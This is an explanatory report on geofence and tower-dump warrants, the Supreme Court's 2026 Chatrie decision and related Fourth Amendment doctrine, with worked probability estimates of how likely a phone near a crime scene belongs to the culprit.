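# Suspicion from location: geofence and tower-dump warrants as precedent for governing automated inference

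## How police search by place and time, and what the law asks before suspicion counts

Police seek an ordinary search warrant when they have some reason to think that a particular person committed a crime. They ask a judge for permission to search that person's house, car or phone records. American police now also start from the place and time of a crime, make a company disclose which phones were there, and look for a suspect among the owners. The warrant they use for this is commonly called a "reverse search warrant", according to the news site The Record.

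Police search by place and time in two main ways. A tower dump is a mobile carrier's disclosure of every phone that connected to a given cell tower during a set time. A geofence warrant orders a company to disclose which devices its location records place inside a drawn boundary, the "geofence," during a set time. In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that obtaining such location data from Google is a search under the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which limits what officials may search and seize. The Court left the validity of the warrant to a lower court, which has since scheduled argument, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026).

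### How a phone's position gets into a company's records

A switched-on phone keeps connecting to nearby cell towers, whatever its owner is doing, so that the network can locate it roughly and route calls to it. Each connection leaves a time-stamped record, called cell-site location information. Carriers keep these records for their own purposes, such as finding weak spots in the network, and customers can't opt out of them or delete them. Each record shows which antenna the phone used, which places the phone somewhere in the sector that antenna covers. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a week of one man's cell-site records. The sectors in that case ranged from one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles.

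The phone can also calculate its own position from GPS satellites, nearby Wi-Fi networks, Bluetooth beacons and the towers, and share it with apps for maps, ride-hailing, weather and fast food. The richest store of this data was Google's Location History, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes, even when the owner was not using the phone. It could locate a phone to within about 20 metres and estimate which floor of a building it was on. The U.S. Supreme Court compared its 720 readings a day with the 101 a day that police had for Carpenter. The smallest sector in Carpenter covered about 250 times the area of a circle with a 20-metre radius, and the largest more than 8,000 times.

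Location History is finer than cell-site data, but each point is only an estimate, whereas a cell-site record shows that a phone connected to a particular tower. The *Joint Appendix* (2026) in the Chatrie case, a volume of lower-court papers, reprints a sworn declaration by Marlo McGriff, who managed the product at Google. He explained that Google stored a radius in metres with each pair of coordinates and aimed for a 68% chance that the phone was inside the circle. When police drew a geofence, Google counted every phone whose estimated point fell within the line, even if much of the circle lay outside. Some people on a geofence list may therefore never have entered the area. The service also missed many people who did, because only about a third of active Google users had it turned on in 2019.

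### From a tower to a list of numbers

*United States v. Spurlock* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, describes one tower dump in unusual detail. In November 2020, sheriff's deputies in Mono County, California, found two people shot and stabbed beside a highway. The next day, a patrol officer found a victim's car, with blood on it, abandoned farther along the same road. One phone was near the bodies and another was in the car. A sergeant reasoned that the killers had probably carried phones too, as most people do, and that few other people would be on a rural road at night. He asked a county judge for the 5 to 11 p.m. records from every tower covering the two spots.

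The judge agreed the same day. Verizon and AT&T had to list the phones that had called, texted or used data through those towers, along with any that had been idle on the network. The sergeant had never written such an application before. The papers gave the "target of warrant" as any subjects related to the homicide investigation, without naming anyone. The records covered 1,686 different phones, in a county of about 13,000 people. An investigator went through the carrier's spreadsheet by hand and looked up the numbers that interested him in a commercial database of public records. With other detective work, he tied several of them to people of interest. About 90 later warrants referred to the tower dump or to evidence that came from it.

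A single tower dump gives police a long list of phone numbers and little to sort it by. The method is far more useful when the same offender has struck more than once, because investigators can look for numbers that recur. *Privacy in the Dumps* (Lux 2020) describes the pursuit of two robbers known as the High Country Bandits. Tower dumps for four robberies returned 150,000 phone numbers, and only two appeared near all four. Both belonged to the robbers. Because the method works by elimination, police also had to collect records for the other 149,998 numbers.

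### Google's three steps

Police modelled the first geofence warrants on tower dumps and asked Google to identify everyone in an area. Google considered its data too revealing for that, so it worked out a three-step protocol with law enforcement, which investigators in Chatrie followed. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and security footage appeared to show him talking on a phone as he approached. With no other leads, detectives drew a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the building.

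1. *An anonymous list.* Google disclosed the phones inside the circle during the hour around the robbery, with code numbers in place of names. For each phone the police received coordinates, times, the source of each reading and the confidence radius. There were 19 users.
2. *Wider movements of a subset.* Officers picked nine of the 19. Google then disclosed where those nine had been over two hours, inside the circle or anywhere else, still without names.
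3. *Names.* Officers picked three of the nine, and Google handed over their names, email addresses and phone numbers. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and left for a residential district straight after it.

At each step, the list shrank and police got more information about each remaining person. One warrant covered all three steps, and police did not go back to a judge between them. Its only description of how officers would choose phones was that they would "attempt to narrow down the list" by comparing movements with the known facts of the crime. The second batch of data was "anonymous" only in a limited sense, because it showed trips to private homes, a school and a hospital, and a trail that ends at someone's front door can reveal who they are.

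To answer a tower dump, a carrier looks up the records of the towers concerned. For a geofence warrant, Google could not tell in advance whose phones had been in the circle, so it had to check the stored coordinates of every user of the service. In its 2019 brief, also in the *Joint Appendix*, Google gave this as a reason to regard a geofence search as more intrusive than a tower dump. The argument has some force, but police never saw the records that did not match, and much depends on whether a computer intrudes on people when it checks and rejects their records.

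### Growth, and the change of July 2025

Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It counted 982 in 2018 and 11,554 in 2020, according to IAPP's *Google publishes history of US geofence warrants* (2021). Google had earlier said that requests rose more than 1,500% from 2017 to 2018, which implies about 60 in 2017. At times, geofence warrants made up roughly a quarter of the US warrants the company received. Nearly all came from state and local police, with federal agencies accounting for just 4%, according to a TechCrunch report carried in beSpacific's *Google says geofence warrants make up one-quarter of all US demands* (2021).

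Many of the requests were very broad. Google (2026) says in its brief to the Supreme Court that it had objected to more than 3,000 geofence warrants on constitutional grounds since 2022. The police never replied in over 2,500 of those cases. One warrant covered 489 acres of Albuquerque, New Mexico, and would have taken in more than 3,000 users, over a thousand of them at a funeral service. The main suspect was not among them because he had never turned Location History on. These examples show what some officers were willing to ask for, but they do not show what a typical warrant looked like because Google chose them to argue for tighter limits.

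Google announced in December 2023 that it would move Location History from its servers to users' own devices, and it finished by July 2025. It can no longer search the data, so it can no longer answer geofence warrants for it. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have also received geofence warrants, although a federal appeals judge described Google as the only company known to respond. Other firms still collect location data. *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (UNC School of Government, 2026) gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice allows it to record customers' precise location and sets no specific limit on how long it may keep the record.

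Tower dumps did not depend on Google, and police kept seeking them. Court Watch's *Judge rules tower dumps search inherently unconstitutional* mentions one that led federal agents to a man accused of a string of gun-store robberies in Pennsylvania in 2025, and a 2026 request for another over vandalism at an aviation facility in Vermont.

### What the Fourth Amendment asks

The amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures", so a court first has to decide whether police carried out a *search*. Since Katz v. United States in 1967, the usual test has been whether officials intruded on something a person sought to keep private, and whether society accepts that expectation of privacy as reasonable. If there was no search, police needed no warrant and no reason. Government lawyers have often relied on the *third-party doctrine* to show that no search took place. Under this rule, people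 lose protection for information they voluntarily hand to a business. The doctrine comes from two 1970s decisions about bank records and dialled telephone numbers. The Supreme Court declined in 2018 to extend it to a week of cell-site records, and in 2026 to Location History.

If there was a search, police normally needed a warrant, which a judge may issue only on *probable cause*. For a search, this means a fair probability that evidence will turn up in the place searched, and for an arrest, a fair probability that the person committed a crime. In an ordinary investigation police tend to have both, since they search a house because they suspect whoever lives there. In a reverse search, they may expect to find evidence without suspecting any particular person. The Virginia detectives had a decent reason to think that Google held a record of the robber's phone, but no reason to suspect any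 one of the 19 people whose records they obtained first. The government argued in *Chatrie* that probable cause to believe Google held useful information was enough, and much of the disagreement over these warrants is about whether that is right.

*Reasonable suspicion* is a lower standard than probable cause. An officer who can point to specific facts about a person may stop them briefly, but may not arrest them on that basis alone. The standard matters once police have used a list of phones to identify someone and an officer wants to act on that information.

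The warrant must also satisfy *particularity*, meaning it must describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized. The rule exists to prevent *general warrants*, which let officers choose whom or what to search. The Fourth Amendment was a response to British officials' use of such warrants before American independence. A geofence warrant specifies an exact area and time period but does not identify people, so both sides can argue that the rule supports them.

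Courts usually exclude evidence that police obtained through an unlawful search. Under the *good-faith exception*, however, the evidence is allowed if officers reasonably relied on a warrant that a court later finds invalid. In Spurlock's case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada agreed with him that the tower dump was a search and that the warrant was a forbidden general warrant, but it refused to suppress any evidence because of this exception.

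### Binding precedent and analogy

How far any of these rulings reaches depends on whether it is binding or only persuasive precedent. A decision binds a lower court when it comes from a higher court in the same chain of appeal and answers the same legal question. In any other case, a judge may follow the decision by analogy, but only after finding that the two cases are alike in the ways that matter, and is free to reject the analogy.

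Tower dumps illustrate both. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in United States v. Smith that geofence warrants are general warrants. That ruling bound a magistrate judge in Mississippi on geofences. To apply it to the tower dumps the FBI requested in February 2025, the judge also had to find that the two techniques were alike, and did so. The Nevada court belongs to a different circuit and was not bound by Smith, but it found the reasoning persuasive and adopted it. Arnold & Porter's *Signal Lost* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a district judge upheld the Mississippi refusal and declared tower dumps unconstitutional in themselves. His opinion cites Chatrie thirteen times but does not bind judges in other districts.

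These cases are less similar to automated flags, meaning software that singles out a person, vehicle or device for the attention of enforcement officers. In Virginia and Mono County, people went through the lists and made the choices, and no program ranked the phones. The legal dispute was about how the police got the data, which leaves open what they may infer from data they already hold. Warrants for the identities of people who typed certain search terms into Google are a closer match, but even there the UNC School of Government suggests only that Chatrie may have implications. Anyone who wants to apply these rulings to automated flags must argue by analogy and name the feature that carries over: the number of innocent people swept in, the lack of a reason to suspect any one of them, or the freedom of officers to choose whom to pursue.

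## What the Supreme Court decided in Chatrie, and what it left open

In *Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that police conducted a search when they obtained a robbery suspect's Location History from Google. Five of the six justices in the majority agreed on the reasoning. The police had a warrant, so this ruling alone does not settle whether they acted lawfully.

### The robbery and the warrant

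At about 4:50 p.m. on 20 May 2019, a man handed a teller at the Midlothian credit union a note demanding $100,000. He threatened to hurt her and her family, and claimed to have lookouts outside. When she told him she couldn't get at that much money, he pulled out a gun, ordered everyone to the floor and had the manager open a safe. He left on foot with $195,000.

Witnesses and security cameras showed that the robber had come from the corner of a neighbouring church. Police learned little else, and on 14 June they asked a Virginia magistrate for a geofence warrant. They argued that the method was likely to work because the robber had just been using his phone, and that he might have been talking to an accomplice. The warrant's circle had a 150-metre radius and covered about seven hectares, including the church and the credit union. The first list covered 4:20 to 5:20 p.m., and the wider tracking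 covered 3:50 to 5:50 p.m.

Police cut the list from 19 phones to nine and then to three, but not entirely by choice. They first asked Google for the wider movements and account details of all 19. The warrant did not prevent this, and they shortened the list only because Google insisted.

After more police work, a federal grand jury charged Chatrie with robbery and firearms offences. He asked the trial court to suppress the location data and everything police had found by using it. According to Justice Samuel Alito, that could include a gun matching the robber's, nearly $100,000 in bands signed by the teller, and a confession.

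### How the lower courts divided

In *United States v. Chatrie* (2022), a judge in the Eastern District of Virginia found that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception. The main reason for finding a violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *Federal Geofence Search Warrant Decision Emphasizes Need for Particularity* (2022), was that police had no probable cause specific to each of the 19 users. The judge also worried about innocent people inside the geofence. They would never learn that police had their data, so they could not object, and Chatrie had no standing to object for them. The opinion calls this a potential "right without a remedy" (quoted in Techdirt's *Fourth Circuit Finds In Favor Of Geofence Dragnet Deployed To Catch Robbery*).

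Chatrie appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia. In July 2024, a three-judge panel ruled two to one that the police had not conducted a search and so had not needed a warrant. Richardson (2024), in *United States v. Okello Chatrie*, wrote for the majority that Chatrie had voluntarily exposed two hours of location data to Google and could not reasonably expect it to stay private. Judge James Wynn dissented, arguing that there had been a search and that the warrant lacked both probable cause and particularity.

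The full Fourth Circuit then reheard the case. Its joint ruling, *United States v. Chatrie* (2025), is a single sentence affirming the trial court. In separate opinions, the judges split seven to seven on whether there had been a search. The fifteenth, Chief Judge Diaz, took no view, according to a count quoted in *SCOTUS Hands Down Limited 4th Amendment Win In Geofence Warrant Case* (Cushing, 2026). Most of the seven who found a search also thought the warrant defective, but most of them would still have admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception.

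North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2025) quotes two of the judges, who disagreed. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson thought there had been no search and saw no justification for "emergent judicial hostility" towards a new investigative tool. Judge Wynn complained that the court had wasted a chance to clarify the law. Chatrie had now lost three times, for contradictory reasons. The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether police had violated the Fourth Amendment, but declined to review the good-faith issue.

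### Why the majority found a search

Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She started from *Carpenter*, the 2018 cell-site case, in which police investigating a string of robberies made a suspect's wireless carriers hand over his location records without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search because people reasonably expect to keep "the whole of their physical movements" from the government. Police had rarely tailed anyone for long because it was difficult and expensive, but cell-site records let them reconstruct anyone's movements cheaply and after the fact.

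*Chatrie* raised two issues that the *Carpenter* Court had left open. The *Carpenter* Court limited its holding to seven or more days of records and did not say whether police needed a warrant for fewer. It also declined to rule on requests for records from every device in an area.

Kagan reasoned that everything the Court had relied on in *Carpenter* applied to Location History "as well or better". The data is more precise than cell-site records and is recorded more often. Police also don't have to choose a target beforehand, because the records already cover any place that later interests them, including a protest march or a private home. She also noted that few people know cell-site records exist, whereas Google's users looked up their own Location History to find a restaurant they had liked or to see how far they had walked. She compared it to a personal journal, and to the emails and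 photographs that people keep on a company's servers and still regard as their own.

The government's main argument was that two hours of data reveals too little to count as a search. Kagan replied that a single visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer can be private, and that a geofence lets police choose such a place and see who came. She also denied that police must collect a minimum amount of data before the Fourth Amendment applies. In the 1967 *Katz* case, for instance, police had recorded only 18 minutes of conversation. A time limit would also be easy to evade. She asked whether police who could take six hours of data without a warrant could take six more after a half-hour gap.

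Kagan's broadest argument concerned the database behind the request. Google's records covered all of a user's movements, and police could use hindsight to choose the two hours they wanted. She saw that choice as "a practical benefit to the government" and not as a limit on its power. Her argument shifts the focus from the data police received to the data they could reach. The length of the period still matters under her approach, but later, when a judge considers whether a warrant is narrow enough.

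At oral argument, the government's lawyer accepted that tracking someone into a private home, even for two hours, would "probably" be a search. The lawyer pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home, but officers can't know where a phone went until they have looked at the data, and the Court has long judged a search by what officers knew when they began it. It is hard to see how the government could keep both its concession and its two-hour exemption.

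The remaining issue was the third-party doctrine, which concerns information that people hand to a business. The government stressed that Location History was optional and that only about a third of Google account holders had turned it on. Kagan answered that Google prompted users repeatedly and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. The prompt did not explain how often or how precisely Google would record their position. She also doubted the one-third figure because it appeared to count account holders in countries such as China, where collecting the data is illegal.

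Her deeper objection was that nearly everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to something. Sending an email or saving a calendar entry also takes a deliberate act and leaves private material with a company. If that were enough to forfeit protection, little on a phone would be protected. The majority therefore held that people do not share their information with the state "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

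### Gorsuch's property argument

Justice Neil Gorsuch supplied the sixth vote but rejected the majority's test. He argued that nobody knows whether a "reasonable expectation of privacy" means what people actually expect or what they ought to expect, and that judges are poorly suited to decide either. He would instead apply the text of the Fourth Amendment, which protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects". When the amendment was adopted, he wrote, "effects" meant personal property of almost any kind.

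Gorsuch then asked whether the data belonged to Chatrie. Google called it "your" information in its agreement with him. Chatrie could review, edit, export or delete it, and Google promised to guard it against unauthorised access. Virginia law treats computer data as property. Google held the records and could use them for some purposes, but Chatrie could still own them, just as a diner who hands his car keys to a valet still owns the car. Gorsuch concluded that the government searched Chatrie's property when it made Google look through his data, and again when officers examined the results and demanded more.

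Gorsuch places the search earlier than Kagan, who described it as happening when police gained access to the data. If compelling Google to look through someone's records is itself a search, the millions of other users whose records Google had to check and reject may have been searched too, although Gorsuch did not go that far. But his test may protect less when the data is a carrier's cell-site records. Customers can't edit or delete those records, so they mostly lack the features that made Location History look like Chatrie's property.

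Alito disputed the property claim. He argued that police received only a spreadsheet of facts that Google had drawn from Chatrie's files, not the files themselves, and that nobody owns the fact that Chatrie was at a credit union at a certain time. He added that if Chatrie had written a private memoir of his crimes, police could have asked the proofreader about it. Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, filed in support of the government, also thought that Chatrie probably lacked enough control over the records to claim them as property.

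Law & Liberty's *Chatrie and the Long and Winding Road to Privacy* makes the opposite criticism, that the majority repeatedly called the records the user's own but would not let ownership decide the case. Gorsuch noticed the same language and hoped it was a start.

### The dissenters' case

The three dissenters gave different reasons. Alito thought *Carpenter* was wrong and that the Court should never have taken Chatrie's appeal. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only his argument about taking the case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* and did not object to hearing the appeal, but she wrote in a one-paragraph dissent that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements. Her position is the hardest for the majority to dismiss, since she would only have declined to extend *Carpenter*.

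The dissenters had a good point about the amount of data. At one reading every two minutes, two hours of Location History gives about 60 points for each phone, while a week of cell-site records at the rate in *Carpenter* gives about 700. The Court protected Carpenter because his records could show the whole of his movements, and 60 points cannot show that for anyone. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Court had also allowed officers without a warrant to use a radio beeper to follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. Kagan answered that the beeper only assisted officers who were tailing the car themselves, and that the *Knotts* Court had left room for a different rule if surveillance became more powerful. Her answer explains why access to everyone's past movements is more worrying than a tail. It does less to explain why two hours of one man's travels become more private because a phone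 recorded them, a question Gorsuch also put to the majority.

Alito argued next that the search centred on a credit union, a public place. Some phones might have gone on to private homes, but he regarded that as incidental and thought a court could exclude that part of the data without throwing out the rest. He also argued that Chatrie could not rely on the privacy of people in the church. This argument is stronger for the first list than for the next step, when officers tracked nine phones outside the circle and could not know in advance where those phones had been.

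His argument about choice was stronger. A phone can't make a call without creating cell-site records, but it works well with Location History off. Google also told users in its terms that it could use their location for advertising and might share information with the police. Alito compared Chatrie to a bank customer, who takes the risk that the bank will pass on its records. Kerr, who supported the government, likewise argued that Chatrie lost any protection under *Carpenter* by opting in. But he advised the Court not to rely on the government's main argument, which was that the time period was short and the data from the early stages had no names.

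Alito also asked where the new protection ends. Card payments can reveal someone's religion, politics and medical treatment, yet police need no warrant for them under the Court's 1976 decision on bank records. He listed Amazon purchases, Google searches and transactions on the payment app Venmo as other unclear cases. Kagan offered no test for deciding which of these records are protected. This matters for any system that flags people based on their spending or browsing, because *Chatrie* establishes protection only for the location of their phones.

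Alito's remaining objections were about whether the Court should have ruled at all. Google could no longer answer warrants for Location History, so the decision concerned an obsolete procedure. Nor was it likely to help Chatrie. To defeat the good-faith exception, he would have to show one of the following:

- The police knowingly or recklessly gave false information in their application.
- The magistrate approved it without exercising any judgement.
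- The application contained almost no supporting facts.
- The warrant was so plainly defective that no reasonable officer would have relied on it.

Nothing in the majority opinion bears on any of these, so Alito called the opinion advisory. Kagan replied that the Fourth Circuit could still reconsider good faith. She added that the decision that created the good-faith exception allows courts to settle the constitutional question first, so that police know what to do in future. She defended the Court's right to decide the case, but Alito is probably right that Chatrie himself gains little.

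The claim that the decision is obsolete is weaker. The U.S. Supreme Court worded its holding to cover historical cell-phone location information, "Location History as much as" cell-site records, and carriers still keep cell-site records. That closed the gap *Carpenter* had left for periods under a week. A district judge has already drawn on the decision in a ruling against tower dumps.

### What the Court did not decide

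The majority left open whether the Midlothian warrant met the probable cause and particularity requirements at each of its three steps. Chatrie argues that the first step amounted to a general warrant, and that the later steps let officers decide for themselves whom to investigate further. The government replies that police had good reason to think Google held useful information, and that the officers used reasonable discretion. Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have held at least the second and third steps unlawful. The other seven justices did not say whether the warrant was valid.

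Kerr's analysis shows that the answer could differ from one step to the next. He thought the limits on time and space made the first list acceptable, and he rejected the idea that every geofence warrant is a general warrant. But even though he was writing in support of the government, he said it was unclear whether the second step was constitutional.

The Court discussed probable cause only briefly, drawing on older cases. The majority repeated the "fair probability" standard and added that the evidence must be of a kind that would help catch or convict an offender. It called probable cause "a fluid concept" and attached no percentage to it.

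This test concerns the probability of finding evidence, and the Court never says how probable it must be that a person on the list is guilty. That leaves room for two readings of the warrant. If police searched one place, Google's database, they needed only a fair probability that it held evidence about the robber. If they searched the separate records of 19 people, as the district court reasoned, they needed a reason to look at each person's records, and their only reason was that the person had been near the credit union.

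The majority also kept the usual exception for emergencies. Police may still be able to obtain location data without a warrant when the need is urgent enough to make that reasonable, and the Court said its ruling cast no doubt on such searches.

### The case returns to the Fourth Circuit

The Supreme Court vacated the Fourth Circuit's judgment and told it to consider the warrant step by step. On 20 October 2026, Mealey's reported on a supplemental brief in the case and said the Fourth Circuit had set argument, which is due on 9 December 2026. Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports that a former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the court to find the warrant too broad.

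The Fourth Circuit must also reconsider good faith, on which a majority of its judges ruled against Chatrie in 2025. It could find that the police violated his rights and still leave his conviction in place. Its view of the warrant will matter more to other investigations than whether the evidence is suppressed, because magistrates in the circuit would learn from it what to require before signing another geofence warrant.

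## How likely it is that a phone near the crime belongs to the culprit

The Virginia detectives began with 19 phones and, as far as they knew, one robber. What they could fairly do next depends on how likely each phone was to be his. A first estimate is 1 in 19 for each phone, but other facts about the crime and the phones can change it greatly.

### The average chance on a list

Suppose there is one culprit, who carries one phone. Let *k* be the number of phones on the list and *c* the probability that the culprit's phone is one of them. If police know nothing that separates one phone from another, each has the same chance of being the culprit's:

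chance per phone = *c* ÷ *k*

If the company was certain to have recorded the culprit (*c* = 1), each of the 19 phones has a 5.3% chance of being the culprit's. If *c* is one-third, that chance falls to 1.8%, or one in 57, and there is a two-in-three chance that all 19 phones belong to innocent people.

An estimated one-third of Google users had Location History on, but that share is a shaky guide to *c*. Criminal Legal News' *Beyond Geofence Warrants* dates the estimate to October 2018, seven months before the robbery, and puts it at about 592 million accounts. Kerr points out that it is unclear whether the share counts accounts or phones, and how many people have an active Google account. He also suspects that few offenders had the service on. Richard Salgado, who helped write Google's policy on these warrants, told him the warrants were not "much more than investigative lottery tickets"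 and that police gave up on many before asking for names. That suggests a *c* well below one-third, although it is one man's recollection. Court cases give the opposite impression because defendants only challenge searches that led to a charge.

The chance that matters for probable cause is *c* (33% in the example) if police searched one database, and *c* ÷ *k* (1.8%) if they searched 19 people's records. Kerr suggests in a footnote that Chatrie could have argued that even *c* was too low.

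A chance of one in 57 is low, but if the robber could have been any of 500,000 local adults, being on the list makes a person almost 9,000 times more likely to be him. The chance also rises with the number of culprits. The robber claimed to have lookouts, and if there were three culprits, each as likely to be recorded, the average chance would be 16% or 5.3%.

Davidson and Byers (2026) argue in *The Problem of Dynamic Spatial Sampling and Geofence Surveillance* that a fixed radius sweeps in more bystanders where people are more densely packed. In an area ten times as crowded as Midlothian, the same 150-metre circle would return about 190 users, and the average chance would drop to 0.5% or 0.2%. They propose that a magistrate first set the acceptable number of people, then work out the radius from anonymised density maps. For a fixed number of people, the radius shrinks with the square root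 of density, so keeping the list at 19 in the crowded area would require a radius of about 47 metres.

Police also cut the list themselves, to nine phones and then three. A shorter list doesn't make anyone on it more suspicious unless the officers had good reasons for dropping the others. If they had picked three phones at random, each would still have a one-in-57 chance of being the culprit's, but if they had dropped only innocent people's phones, the chance would be *c* ÷ 3, which is 33% or 11%. The actual chance is hard to place in that range. The detective had told Google that nine of the phones "may fit the more likely profile", but the district court saw no sign that he explained exactly why he chose those nine.

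### What the footage and a suspicious route add

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change when new evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the phone is the culprit's, divided by the probability of seeing it if the phone belongs to someone innocent. Forensic scientists use such ratios for DNA, voices, faces and glass, according to *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025). *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016) describes a theory in which the expert supplies the ratio and the judge or juror supplies the starting odds.

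The footage shows the robber apparently on a phone. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of robbers carry a phone, and that cameras show 10% of those robbers apparently on a call, along with 0.5% of robbers without a phone, because a hand held to the face can look like a phone call. The footage then raises the chance that he had a phone from 80% to 99%. If one phone in three had Location History on, *c* rises from 27% to 33%, and the average chance for the 19 phones rises from 1.4% to 1.7%.

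The footage helps so little because Location History logged positions whether or not the owner was on a call, so the footage can't show which phone was his. The same footage can be more useful when combined with a carrier's records. *Commonwealth vs. Jerron Perry* (Gaziano, 2022), a decision of the highest court in Massachusetts, describes tower dumps that listed the time and length of each communication. With records like those, police could have kept only the phones that were on a call at 4:50 p.m. But the dumps in that case left out phones that were merely switched on, so a culprit who made no call and sent no text would not appear.

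A phone's route does distinguish it from the others. Suppose 60% of culprits' phones and 3% of innocent people's phones would show a route like Chatrie's, arriving shortly before the robbery and leaving straight after it. The likelihood ratio is then 20, so such a route multiplies the odds that the phone is the culprit's by 20. With *c* = 1, the odds rise from 1:18 to 20:18, a 53% chance. With *c* = 1/3, they rise from 1:56 to 20:56, a 26% chance.

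These results depend on the invented 3%, and that figure depends on how loosely officers define a suspicious route. The district court describes two other phones that police tracked. One came from a hospital, entered the circle at 4:41, and two minutes later was in a residential neighbourhood, where it stayed. The other was inside the credit union at 4:31 and then returned to the house it had started from. Both had left before the robbery, so Chatrie's timing fits far better. But if "suspicious" meant any phone that stopped by around that time and then went to a house, all three would qualify. If 30% of innocent phones fitted the description, the ratio would be only 2 and the chance 10% or 3.4%. Officers who choose a description after seeing the routes can always find one that fits only one phone.

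That leads to a common mistake, which is to treat the best match on a list as a match. Some phone on any list will fit the crime better than the rest, even if the culprit's phone isn't there. Suppose officers fix the strict description in advance and exactly one of the 19 phones fits it. The fact that the other 18 don't fit helps the case against its owner a little:

| Chance that the phone is the culprit's (illustrative) | *c* = 1 | *c* = one-third |
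|---|---|---|
| Any one of the 19, with nothing else known | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| A phone with the suspicious route, taken by itself | 53% | 26% |
| The only phone of the 19 with that route | 73% | 31% |

In the bottom right-hand case, there is a 58% chance that the culprit's phone was not on the list. Police will miss this possibility if they only compare the candidates with one another.

DNA evidence has a similar problem. *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* (2026) tests several ways of weighing a match between a suspect's genetic profile and a trace from a crime. Coincidental matches were very rare, but when one occurred, every method produced a likelihood ratio that strongly favoured the prosecution. These ratios tended to be lower than those for true matches, but not by enough to protect an innocent suspect.

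### Phones shown in the wrong place

All of this assumes that the phones on the list were inside the geofence. Google's first batch of data in *Chatrie* had 210 location points, each with a 68% confidence radius. According to the district court, the largest radius was about 387 metres, which gives a circle with almost seven times the area of the geofence. That larger circle included a restaurant, a hotel, flats, a home for older people and two busy streets.

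A rough calculation shows what a radius like that could mean. Assume that errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely in every direction, and that the estimated point is at the exact centre of the fence. For a reported radius of *R* metres, the chance that the phone was really within 150 metres is:

1 − 0.32^((150 ÷ *R*)²)

The chance that the phone was inside the geofence is only 16% when the uncertainty radius is 387 metres, but 97% when it is 84 metres. If the estimated point lies on the boundary, the chance is at most about half, however small the radius.

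The 16% figure is much too pessimistic for the actual user, though. Critics who quote only the 387-metre radius are choosing the least precise reading in the file. Thirty seconds earlier, the same phone had reported the same coordinates with a radius of about 84 metres. An FBI agent testified that the phone seemed to be moving and had for some reason failed to get a new centre point. The judge accepted that its owner was probably not far outside the fence.

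A user the defence called "Mr. Blue" is a better example of the problem. His phone left a block of flats at 4:34, appeared inside the geofence at 4:35, and 27 seconds later was outside it on a road along its edge. By 4:37 he seemed to be driving down another street. The defence expert thought he may never have been inside the geofence, but police still obtained two hours of his movements. Experts for both sides agreed that geofences can include people who weren't there and miss people who were.

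The two kinds of error affect the calculation differently. Counting people who were never there makes *k* too large. If four of the 19 were outside the area, the other 15 have an average chance of 6.7% of being the culprit, instead of 5.3% (with *c* = 1), and the four have none. But police don't know which four, so they may investigate someone who was driving past.

Google can miss a phone that was at the scene, which lowers *c*. The FBI agent put the gap between readings at two minutes on average, while the defence expert found six minutes in the sample he checked. A robber who stayed for ten minutes would leave about five readings with a two-minute gap but only one or two with a six-minute gap, so it is more plausible that Google missed the phone entirely if the defence expert was right. If Google missed one phone in ten, a *c* of 33% would fall to 30%.

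Location error also limits how much a smaller fence can help. If a phone's estimated location is at the centre of a fence with a 150-metre radius, and the estimate has an error radius of 84 metres, the phone is almost certainly inside the fence. If the fence's radius is cut to 47 metres to keep the list of phones short in a crowded area, the chance that the phone is inside falls to about 30%.

### Matching phones across several scenes

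Police investigating a series of crimes can check which phones were near more than one of them. Suppose a region has 500,000 phones and each tower dump returns 5,000 of them, drawn at random. A given phone then has a 1% chance of appearing at any one scene. On average, chance alone would put 50 phones at both of two given scenes (500,000 × 0.01 × 0.01) and 0.5 at all of three. If the culprit's phone is certain to appear in every dump, a phone found at two scenes has about a 2% chance of being the culprit's, because about 50 other phones also match. A phone found at three scenes has about a two in three chance.

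A prosecutor could make the three-scene match sound far stronger than it is by citing the one-in-a-million probability that a particular innocent person's phone would turn up at all three scenes. Treating that figure as the probability that a matched person is innocent is the *prosecutor's fallacy*, which confuses the chance of a match if someone is innocent with the chance that someone is innocent given a match. Police compared 500,000 phones, so they should expect an average of 0.5 coincidental matches. If the culprit's phone always leaves a record, about one match in three will be to an innocent person. If it has only a 50% chance of leaving a record at each scene, police will find it at all three only one time in eight, and four matches in five will be to innocent people.

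The result also depends on how many phones could have been at the scenes, which police may not know. Suppose each of the four dumps in the case of the High Country Bandits, the robbers in Lux's example, held 37,500 numbers. If the region had one million phones, about two would appear in all four dumps by chance alone, which is how many the FBI found. If it had five million, the expected number would be 0.02. The FBI had the right men, but the same match could be weak or strong evidence depending on how many phones were in the region.

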